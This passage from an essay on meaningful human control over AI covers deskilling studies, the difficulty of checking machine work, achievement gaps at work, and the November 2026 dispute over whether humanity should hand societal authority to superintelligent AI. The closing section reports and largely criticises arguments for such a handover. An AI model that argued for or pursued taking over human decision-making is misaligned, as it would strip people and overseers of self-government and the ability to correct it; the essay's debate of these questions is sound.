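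Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published a larger trial in 2025 with about a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Fan reports that students with ordinary access to GPT-4 did 48 per cent better on mathematics practice problems than students without AI, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam without it. A second group, whose version gave hints instead of answers, did 127 per cent better in practice. They showed no detectable deficit in the exam but no clear gain either, so practice scores were a poor guide to learning in both groups.

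In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University reviewed 52 papers that could establish cause and effect. They concluded that students seem to learn more when they use AI to understand material than when they use it to produce their work, though neither use helps consistently. In one experiment with 211 American undergraduates, those who used AI to learn about an unfamiliar topic knew more about it afterwards and a week later. Those who mainly used it to draft an essay wrote better essays at the time, but not when they later wrote without it.

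One study in the review used data from an online mathematics platform. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on text practice problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs. They also did worse on text problems relative to graph problems in supervised tests. This suggests that the effect also occurs outside experiments, though the data did not show who had used a chatbot.

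AI use may hinder stronger learners less. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Those whose practice records showed more signs of AI use improved more slowly, except for people who also appeared on the rosters of elite contests. Those contests prohibit AI, so they may select people who use it to practise more rather than less.

### Replacing one skill with another

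Some apparent loss of skill may be a change in what the job requires. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation". If software finds the polyps, a doctor can concentrate on bringing the whole bowel wall into view and deciding which growths matter. They compare this shift to those that came with calculators and autopilots, and think it becomes unsafe only when hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the software is absent or misleading.

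This is a reasonable hope, but van de Sande and colleagues go too far when they say the Polish study shows reallocation already happening. The study found that doctors detected fewer adenomas, but did not show that they had become better at anything else.

There is some evidence that fluency with AI tools is a new skill in programming. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) found that it was separate from general engineering experience, and that seniority did not reliably predict it. One participant's company already judges job candidates partly on the quality of their prompts. But control depends more on evaluating code than on prompting for it, and a person can get good code from a machine without being able to see what is wrong with it. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) cites research in which novices were less able to evaluate generated code, and notes that people without the relevant knowledge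 may assume that code is correct because it runs.

Vallor also doubts that new skills will make up for the lost ones this time. In earlier waves of automation, people eventually found new and richer kinds of skilled work. *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* (2017) warns that this pattern may break down as employers find it increasingly convenient to replace human judgement with machine expertise, or something that resembles it.

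### When checking is easier than doing

Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it, which weakens the argument that control requires the skill to do the work. For example, few people could quickly find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone who remembers school arithmetic can confirm that 83 and 97 do.

The gap between the skill needed to do the work and the skill needed to check it is much wider for computer-checked proofs. Claude's solution to the invariant subspace problem required an idea that mathematicians had failed to find for decades, but a small program can check its steps. People still have to compare the formal statement with the original question, but that takes much less mathematical skill than finding the proof.

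People can also lose many skills without much harm. Hardly anyone now extracts square roots by hand, yet engineers seem no less in charge of their bridges. Calculators are reliable and easy to replace, and a rough estimate exposes most typing errors. Bainbridge's operators had none of these advantages, because their machines failed in unfamiliar ways and they could not easily replace the plant.

It is easier to check what a machine has found than whether it has missed something. If diagnostic software marks a spot on the bowel wall, the doctor only has to look at that spot, but if it marks nothing, the doctor can confirm the result only by searching the whole bowel, which is the original job. Similarly, a lawyer can quickly confirm that a case cited by a machine exists, but may have to redo the research to find out whether the machine missed a more important one. Reviewers who look only at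 what a machine has flagged will therefore find checking easy but miss the machine's omissions, which are the hardest errors to catch.

A reviewer can check some legal judgements only by making the judgement themselves. To check whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military gain, a reviewer has to weigh the two, as the first person should have done. A reviewer who can't do this can confirm only that someone recorded an assessment.

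The illustrator who picks one of 120 images exercises taste by choosing, but may not need to be able to draw. Many good editors could not write the novels they improve. Still, someone who has drawn a hundred dogs will probably notice sooner that a foreleg bends in the wrong place.

So control requires the ability to recognise a bad result, and the remaining question for each job is whether people can learn this without doing the work. One hint comes from a trial, described by Walker and colleagues, that gave Turkish secondary teachers a general AI tool. The teachers used it mainly to generate materials, which they hardly revised. Test scores did not change significantly overall, but they fell among pupils whose teachers had below-average records. Perhaps the better teachers were better at spotting poor material, though the trial did not test this.

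Good design can also reduce the skill that checking requires. The programmers in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* could understand code they had not written if it followed their team's conventions. The paper suggests tools should highlight code that departs from those conventions, so that reviewers can concentrate on the parts that need close reading.

### Who will train the next reviewers

Beginners have traditionally developed judgement by doing the easier work, which is often the first work an organisation automates. Fan cites early studies that found junior hiring fell at firms that adopt AI, and economic models in which automating entry-level tasks keeps juniors from picking up unwritten know-how.

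The damage would be slow to appear. Suppose a bank has 30 experienced loan officers, one retires each year, and it hires no juniors. After ten years it still has 20 people who learned to lend before the software arrived. Its error rate may look fine throughout, because those officers can still catch mistakes. A bank that trains juniors may also lose them to a competitor that doesn't, so each bank has a reason to let the others pay for training.

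Slow feedback is a further difficulty. A trainee who approves a loan today may not learn for years whether it was a good decision, and may have changed jobs by then.

### Practice without the machine

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or train on a simulator if that isn't practical. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training also has to teach general ways of solving problems. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice on the job.

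Van de Sande and colleagues recommend much the same for doctors, with scheduled periods of "AI-off" practice and separate records of how well they perform with and without the software. No trial seems to have measured whether this preserves skill. The Polish study is discouraging, because the trial's timetable had doctors do nearly half of their examinations in the second period without the software (648 of 1,382). If they did lose skill, that much ordinary work without AI did not prevent it, though practice with feedback might work better.

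Educators have tested more remedies, with mixed results. Walker and colleagues report these among others:

- Two studies of American students found no significant gain in learning from making them attempt a task before they could use AI, or from offering help when they seemed to be struggling instead of waiting for them to ask.
- Spanish university students scored higher in reading when a system decided whether and when they could use AI than when they had unrestricted access, but no higher than students without AI.
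- An AI tutor for American middle-school students significantly improved results on the material they practised only when they had to answer three questions correctly in a row before moving on.
- In a trial with 199 American college students, those who got answers and explanations immediately did better than those who got hints first, which conflicts with the success of hints in Turkey.

The rule about three correct answers is easy to adapt. A bank could have trainees assess old applications whose outcomes it already knows, tell them right after each assessment whether the borrower repaid, and let them review live cases only after several sound judgements in a row. Trainees would still learn little about wrongful refusals, because the records don't show whether refused applicants would have repaid.

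Experienced officers would get practice by recording their own answers on a sample of live files, which a bank might already ask them to do as a test of deference. Doing this for ten of the 200 daily files, at ten minutes each, would take about a fifth of an eight-hour day. Over the years, the answers would also show whether an officer's unaided judgement was getting worse.

### What long-term data would settle

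None of the 52 papers in the Stanford review shows whether gains from AI tools last over the long term. Fan explains that the wider question of lost skills is also hard to answer, because AI companies have records of millions of conversations but do not know what users can do without the tool, and experiments that test this are mostly small and short. Fan proposes linking consenting users' conversation records to their results on regular tests without AI, and randomly varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints or feedback on their own attempts.

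To study experts, researchers could randomly assign hospitals to use detection software all the time, to use it but have doctors regularly practise without it, or not to use it at all, and then follow them for several years. They would need about 3,400 unaided examinations in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 28 to 25 per cent, half the size of the Polish one, and more to allow for differences between doctors. A study of beginners would have to follow them from the start of training until they are reviewing other people's work or a machine's.

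Researchers should also plant errors in the machine's output, because skill at working alone matters to control mainly if it helps people catch the machine's mistakes. If beginners who had always worked with AI caught as many errors as colleagues who had learned without it, Bainbridge's argument would not apply to that job, however badly the beginners did with the machine off. Moral skill would be harder to test this way, since researchers cannot plant an error in a case where reasonable people disagree about the right answer.

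## Whether keeping people in control keeps their lives meaningful

People can stay in control of machines and still find their work meaningless, although many who want to keep humans in charge also hope that this will keep work and life worthwhile. A loan officer, for example, could have all the time, skill and authority that control requires and still feel that the day had been pointless. If the bank's software is nearly always right, even a careful reading of every file changes very little.

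### The achievement gap

In 2021 the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argued that automation deprives people of chances to achieve things at work, even if they keep their jobs. The argument has four steps:

1. Work is meaningful if workers care about it and it is worth caring about. Both the workplace as a whole and the worker's own tasks have to produce something of value.
2. Achievement is a large part of what makes work meaningful, though company, self-respect and independence matter too.
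3. How much someone has achieved depends on the value of the result, how far they caused it by something other than luck, what it cost them in effort, time and training, and whether they did it freely.
4. Automation tends to make people's own tasks less valuable, reduce what those tasks cost them, and weaken the link between their efforts and the final product.

Danaher and Nyholm conclude that automation creates "achievement gaps", which are valuable results that no person deserves credit for because a machine did the part of the work that would have earned it.

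The third step builds on the philosopher Gwen Bradford, who defines an achievement as something difficult that a person competently causes. Something is difficult because of the effort it takes. To cause it competently, a person must understand well enough how their actions produce it. A lottery winner meets neither condition. Someone who spends an exhausting week pressing buttons at random until a machine starts meets the first but not the second, because they don't understand how their actions started it.

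Bradford allows the result to be worthless in itself, so finishing a very hard jigsaw can be an achievement. Danaher and Nyholm give the result more weight and exclude harmful ones, but they still count neutral ones, such as Lee Sedol's 18 world titles in the board game Go. They count past training as well as effort on the day. A first-time marathon runner may suffer more than a professional, but the professional has given up years to training. By that measure, an illustrator who spots the best of 120 generated images in a minute may deserve some credit for the twenty years that trained their eye.

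When machines take over only part of a job, some people direct the machines, some maintain them, and some carry out their instructions, like a warehouse worker who follows a route planned by an algorithm. Danaher and Nyholm think the people who direct the machines keep the largest share of the achievement, but even they can lose some of it. The programmers of AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016, did not choose its winning moves, and some of those moves surprised them.

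Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, distinguishes two versions of the argument. The weak version is that automation may produce some achievement gaps, and the strong version is that people may end up with fewer chances of achievement overall. AlphaGo's moves support only the weak version, because building AlphaGo was itself a considerable achievement. Danaher and Nyholm expect the new opportunities to go mainly to a small elite, which is plausible, but this is a forecast about jobs, and philosophy can't confirm it.

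Daniel Tigard, who also denies that there are responsibility gaps, accepts in *Workplace automation without achievement gaps* that automation threatens achievement, but he thinks the talk of "gaps" rests on ambiguities. The comparison with responsibility gaps is imperfect, because someone harmed by a machine seems to be owed an answer. If a machine makes a good table and nobody deserves the credit, nobody is owed anything, though the carpenter who would have liked to make it loses out.

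### Responsibility without credit

Suppose the bank gives its officer ten minutes for each application, the whole file to read, and real power to overrule the software. The officer now handles 48 applications a day and agrees with the software on 47 of them. If an applicant complains, the officer can fairly answer for the decision because they had the knowledge and the power to change it.

But the officer has not achieved much. In those 47 cases, the result would have been the same if the officer had signed without reading, so the hard work of reading the files did not bring the results about. Achievement depends on what a person's efforts produce, but someone can be responsible because of a power they did not need to use. A lifeguard, for example, is responsible for the swimmers even on a day when nobody needs rescuing.

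The officer also has fewer chances to achieve something as the software improves. Suppose the officer catches 40 per cent of its errors. If the software is wrong about one file in a hundred, the officer catches about one error a week. If it is wrong about one in a thousand, the officer catches about five a year, while spending the same hours reading and bearing the same responsibility.

Still, looking after people can matter to someone even when nothing goes wrong. Few lifeguards would call a season without a drowning wasted, and an officer who met the applicants might feel the same about looking after them.

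### Deciding what is worth doing

On one of Scott Robbins's readings of "meaningful human control", people should keep control over what counts as good, beautiful or worth doing. Losing that control would probably worry most people more than losing a say in each loan decision.

This kind of control may not require people to make every decision. Robbins points out that a machine might do better than a person in a particular moral situation without being better at deciding what is moral. Software may apply a bank's written rules more consistently than the officer does, but people still set the rules. By contrast, when a program learns someone's grocery list from past purchases, the shopper may like everything in the basket and still not know whether the program chose it for health, for price, or because they were likely to buy it.

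Many standards, however, exist only in the decisions people make. Editors at a publishing house judge novels by taste, without a rulebook, and they form and revise that taste by accepting some manuscripts and rejecting others. If software does the choosing, the editors have no written rule left to control.

Editors can avoid this without reading everything. Suppose a publisher receives 10,000 manuscripts a year, and software passes 100 of them to the editors, who buy ten. The editors make every purchase, but they never see the other 9,900, so they can't notice if the software wrongly rejects manuscripts with slow openings. If one in a hundred of the rejected manuscripts was good enough to buy, editors who read a random 200 of them would have an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one. To control a standard, people therefore seem to need control over some individual decisions, including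 a sample of the software's rejections.

Even then, editors who spend years reading mostly what the software selects may come to prefer that kind of writing, much as people who wrote with an assistant whose suggestions favoured certain opinions moved towards those opinions.

### Games when machines do the work

Danaher is fairly optimistic about what could replace the achievement people would lose at work. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that if machines did the work, people could find achievement in games.

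The idea comes from the philosopher Bernard Suits, whose 1978 book *The Grasshopper* defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but accepts a worse method because otherwise there would be no game. Suits thought that people who had everything they needed would have nothing left to do but play. One character in his utopia wants to make scientific discoveries although computers already hold the answers, so he tries to work them out himself, like someone solving a crossword without looking at the solution.

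Chess suggests that people can accept being outperformed by machines. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and chess programs are now far stronger than any human player. Yet the website Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in 2022. Go players have even learned from the machines. Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021 and found that their decisions became better and more original after superhuman programs arrived.

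Chess has kept its players partly by banning the use of chess engines during tournament games. Correspondence chess allows engines, and nearly every game at the top level is now a draw. The popularity of chess therefore doesn't show that people enjoy supervising a stronger machine.

Not everyone adjusts to machines that play better than people. The Go player Lee Sedol retired in 2019, saying he could no longer be at the top even if he became the best human player. When machines outplay humans, people who want to be the best lose more than people who play for enjoyment.

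Games also lack the valuable results that Danaher and Nyholm expect of meaningful work. A surgeon who loses her job to a robot and takes up chess has replaced saving lives with a pastime. Suits recognised this difficulty, and at the end of the book the Grasshopper fears that people would think their lives worthless if they discovered they were only playing games.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom asks what purposes remain when effort is unnecessary. In such a world, work and most leisure would lose their practical point. People would not need to exercise to stay healthy or shop to find what suited them, and a robot might bring up their children better than they could. Some purposes would survive because they call for a particular person. For example, if a friend wants a song that you wrote yourself, a machine cannot supply it.

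### Being needed

Many of the purposes that survive in Bostrom's world involve other people, which fits the views of those who never thought meaning came mainly from producing things. Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog, in a 2016 article on what work offers besides money, list excellence, contributing to society, community and recognition. Susan Wolf, whose account of meaning Danaher and Nyholm adapt, finds it in active engagement with things worth loving, which can include a sick father as well as a career. A machine might feed him more skilfully than his daughter does, but her visit would still be worthwhile because her being there is what matters to him.

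On this view, control matters much less. The daughter does not have to control her father's treatment, and might be glad to leave it to a machine if that gave her more time to talk to him.

But relationships also depend partly on people needing each other. In *Handing over humanity*, an essay against letting AI run society, Teslo (2026) objects that people who expect machines to replace human labour cannot satisfactorily explain how we would remain useful to one another. A father who could get better advice and livelier company from a machine than from his daughter might see less of her, even if neither of them wanted that.

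### Is control for its own sake make-work?

If a machine is better than its reviewer and the organisation keeps the reviewer only to give someone a purpose, critics could fairly call the job make-work, like paying people to dig holes and fill them in again. It may also harm other people. In the earlier worked example, review added about 16 mistakes per 1,000 files when the bank's software was 99 per cent accurate, and the applicants affected never agreed to bear those mistakes so that the officer could have a purpose.

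Make-work may not even give people the meaning it is supposed to provide. Golfers choose obstacles they know are unnecessary, but an officer who learned that the bank had kept the job going out of kindness might well stop caring about it. Danaher and Nyholm also accept that making a task arbitrarily harder doesn't earn anyone more praise.

Robert Nozick's experience machine suggests a reply. In 1974 Nozick imagined a machine that would give people any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank. He thought people would have good reason not to plug in for life, partly because they want to do certain things and not just feel as if they had done them. He then imagined a less famous "result machine" that would produce in the world whatever its owner would have produced, which is much more like the bank's software. Nozick was disturbed most by "their living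 of our lives for us".

Our reluctance to plug into the experience machine may partly reflect attachment to the lives we already have. In 2010, Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they were already in the machine. Only about half wanted to leave, and when the life outside was in a prison, most chose to stay.

Experiments with real money support Nozick better. David Owens and colleagues (2014) had people bet either on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's. The average participant was willing to give up 8 to 15 per cent of their expected earnings to keep control of the result. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) studied 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, giving some weekly cash and others simple work that paid the same amount. The work improved psychological wellbeing substantially more than the cash did, and 66 per cent of the workers were willing to keep working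 for a while without pay.

So people value control and activity for their own sake, and an organisation that automates a job should count the loss of either as a harm. But Nozick's reply supports doing things more than supervising them. Someone who wants to write a novel will not be satisfied by approving one. A bank that cared about its officers would do better to have them help refused applicants put their finances in order than to pay them for unnecessary signatures.

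Work that a machine could do is not make-work if customers want a person to do it. Danaher and Nyholm mention a furniture company that finishes every piece with hand-drawn art, which is part of what its customers pay for.

### Studies of people who work with AI

Only a few studies have tested how AI affects people's interest in their work. Suqing Wu and colleagues (2025) ran four online experiments in which 3,562 people did tasks such as writing emails and performance reviews. Those who had help from a language model did better work. When they moved on to a different task without it, their intrinsic motivation, or interest in the task itself, fell by an average of 11 per cent, and their boredom rose by 20 per cent. Yet they felt more in control than they had with the model, which counts against the view that control makes work more interesting. But the experiments were short, and almost any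 task might seem dull after a machine has made the previous one easy.

In December 2025 Anthropic published results from interviews Claude had conducted with 1,250 professionals. All 125 of those in creative jobs said they wanted to stay in control of their work, but many also described moments when AI had made the creative decisions. The company had also surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers. Some missed writing code themselves, while one had realised that they enjoyed what they got out of writing code rather than the writing itself. Both kinds of engineer lose an achievement when AI writes the code, but only the first kind seems to mind. Anthropic sells Claude, and its staff are not typical workers.

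Danaher and Nyholm's claim that automation reduces the effort work takes may be true of single tasks but not of whole jobs. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye (2026) spent eight months studying an American technology company with about 200 employees. Employees who used AI worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more of the day, often without anyone asking them to. Danaher and Nyholm would answer that longer hours do not make up for less valuable tasks, but some of these employees were doing things they could not have done before.

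A larger study by Osea Giuntella, Johannes König and Luca Stella (2025) used German survey data from 2000 to 2020 and found no clear harm to the wellbeing or mental health of workers in occupations more exposed to AI. But workers who reported their own exposure to AI were slightly less satisfied with their jobs and lives. The data predate ChatGPT.

We should ignore a 2024 paper's claim that 82 per cent of scientists at a materials company became less satisfied with their work after AI took over much of the job of generating ideas. In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the paper's author had been a student, said that it had no confidence in the data.

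None of this shows what happens to people who mainly approve a machine's work. A company could find out by randomly assigning staff to do a task themselves, do it with a machine's help, or approve what the machine produces, with the same pay and hours for everyone. If those who only approved found their work as meaningful as the others did after a year, achievement would seem to matter less than Danaher and Nyholm think. If they found it much less meaningful even though the results had improved, critics of make-work would have to weigh that loss against the improvement.

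### The dispute of November 2026

The question also applies to politics, where people might stop running their own societies. On 25 November 2026 the news site Axios reported that some employees of Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. Mills (2026) explains the argument in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*: just as people should drive less once self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, it would be irrational or even unethical to refuse to give AI control once it can prevent disasters better than any person.

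Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February Amodei said that people would want to hand life-critical decisions to AI, although he has also said that they will want to stay in charge of many other decisions, even if they decide less well than AI would. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. He added that the AI might derive this from human values, but people would still have given up much of the judgement about what is worth doing.

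Leaders of rival companies objected to the general idea without naming Anthropic. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that we should not accept a "handover" of society to AI.

Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had mixed views on letting AI drive cars, design cancer drugs or write whole programs. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that he also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’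 free will to AI* (2026) that his post did not address his earlier remarks.

Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is useful, but Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, observes that the industry finds the two increasingly hard to separate. Deciding on a loan is a task, but a program that decided every loan in a country would shape that country's economy without anyone having voted to let it govern. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, goes further and argues that companies cannot call it democratic to replace human workers with machines, because nobody voted for it.

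It is hard to say how many people in the industry favour a handover. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) cites an estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports one, but the estimate comes from a single writer, Teslo. The OpenAI executive Dean Ball thinks people mostly expect a handover rather than want it. He said at Harvard that they share an intuition that it is inevitable, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

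Some people do defend handing control to AI. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Teslo quotes, would let a godlike AI arrange the world as it saw fit if people had first satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, meaning that it wanted what was good for them. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that, and how most of humanity would consent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, does not want a handover either, but complains that opponents of one have no workable alternative except not building superintelligence.

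Even if the AI were as benevolent as Alexander imagines, ordinary people would lose influence in a handover. One voter among 50 million hardly ever changes a result, but can still persuade a neighbour, stand for the council, or help to change what the country considers fair. Aristocrats lost much of their influence in the industrial revolution without necessarily living worse, but they lost it to other people, with whom they could still argue, vote and form alliances. After a handover, even the most gifted politician would be outmatched by the AI, as Lee Sedol was at Go.

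A city could partly test whether delegating decisions to an AI leads people to give up control. It could let an AI set its budget for ten years while residents kept the power to change the AI's instructions or take the budget back. If residents stopped following the budget and no longer noticed when it went against their stated wishes, supporters of handing control to AI should worry, because residents would have lost control of the city's priorities as well as the calculations. If residents stayed informed and sometimes overruled the AI, opponents would have less reason to fear that delegation always leads to a handover of control.

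The trial could not settle whether to give up control permanently, since its residents could always end it. It also would not change the minds of people who value self-determination no matter how badly a society governs itself, or of people who care only about results. Amodei falls between these groups. He says that society should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency or security, but that more freedom for AI is clearly desirable in many tasks because it will save lives. Evidence about what people lose by delegating a particular decision, and how many lives delegating it saves, could change the mind of someone who holds both views.
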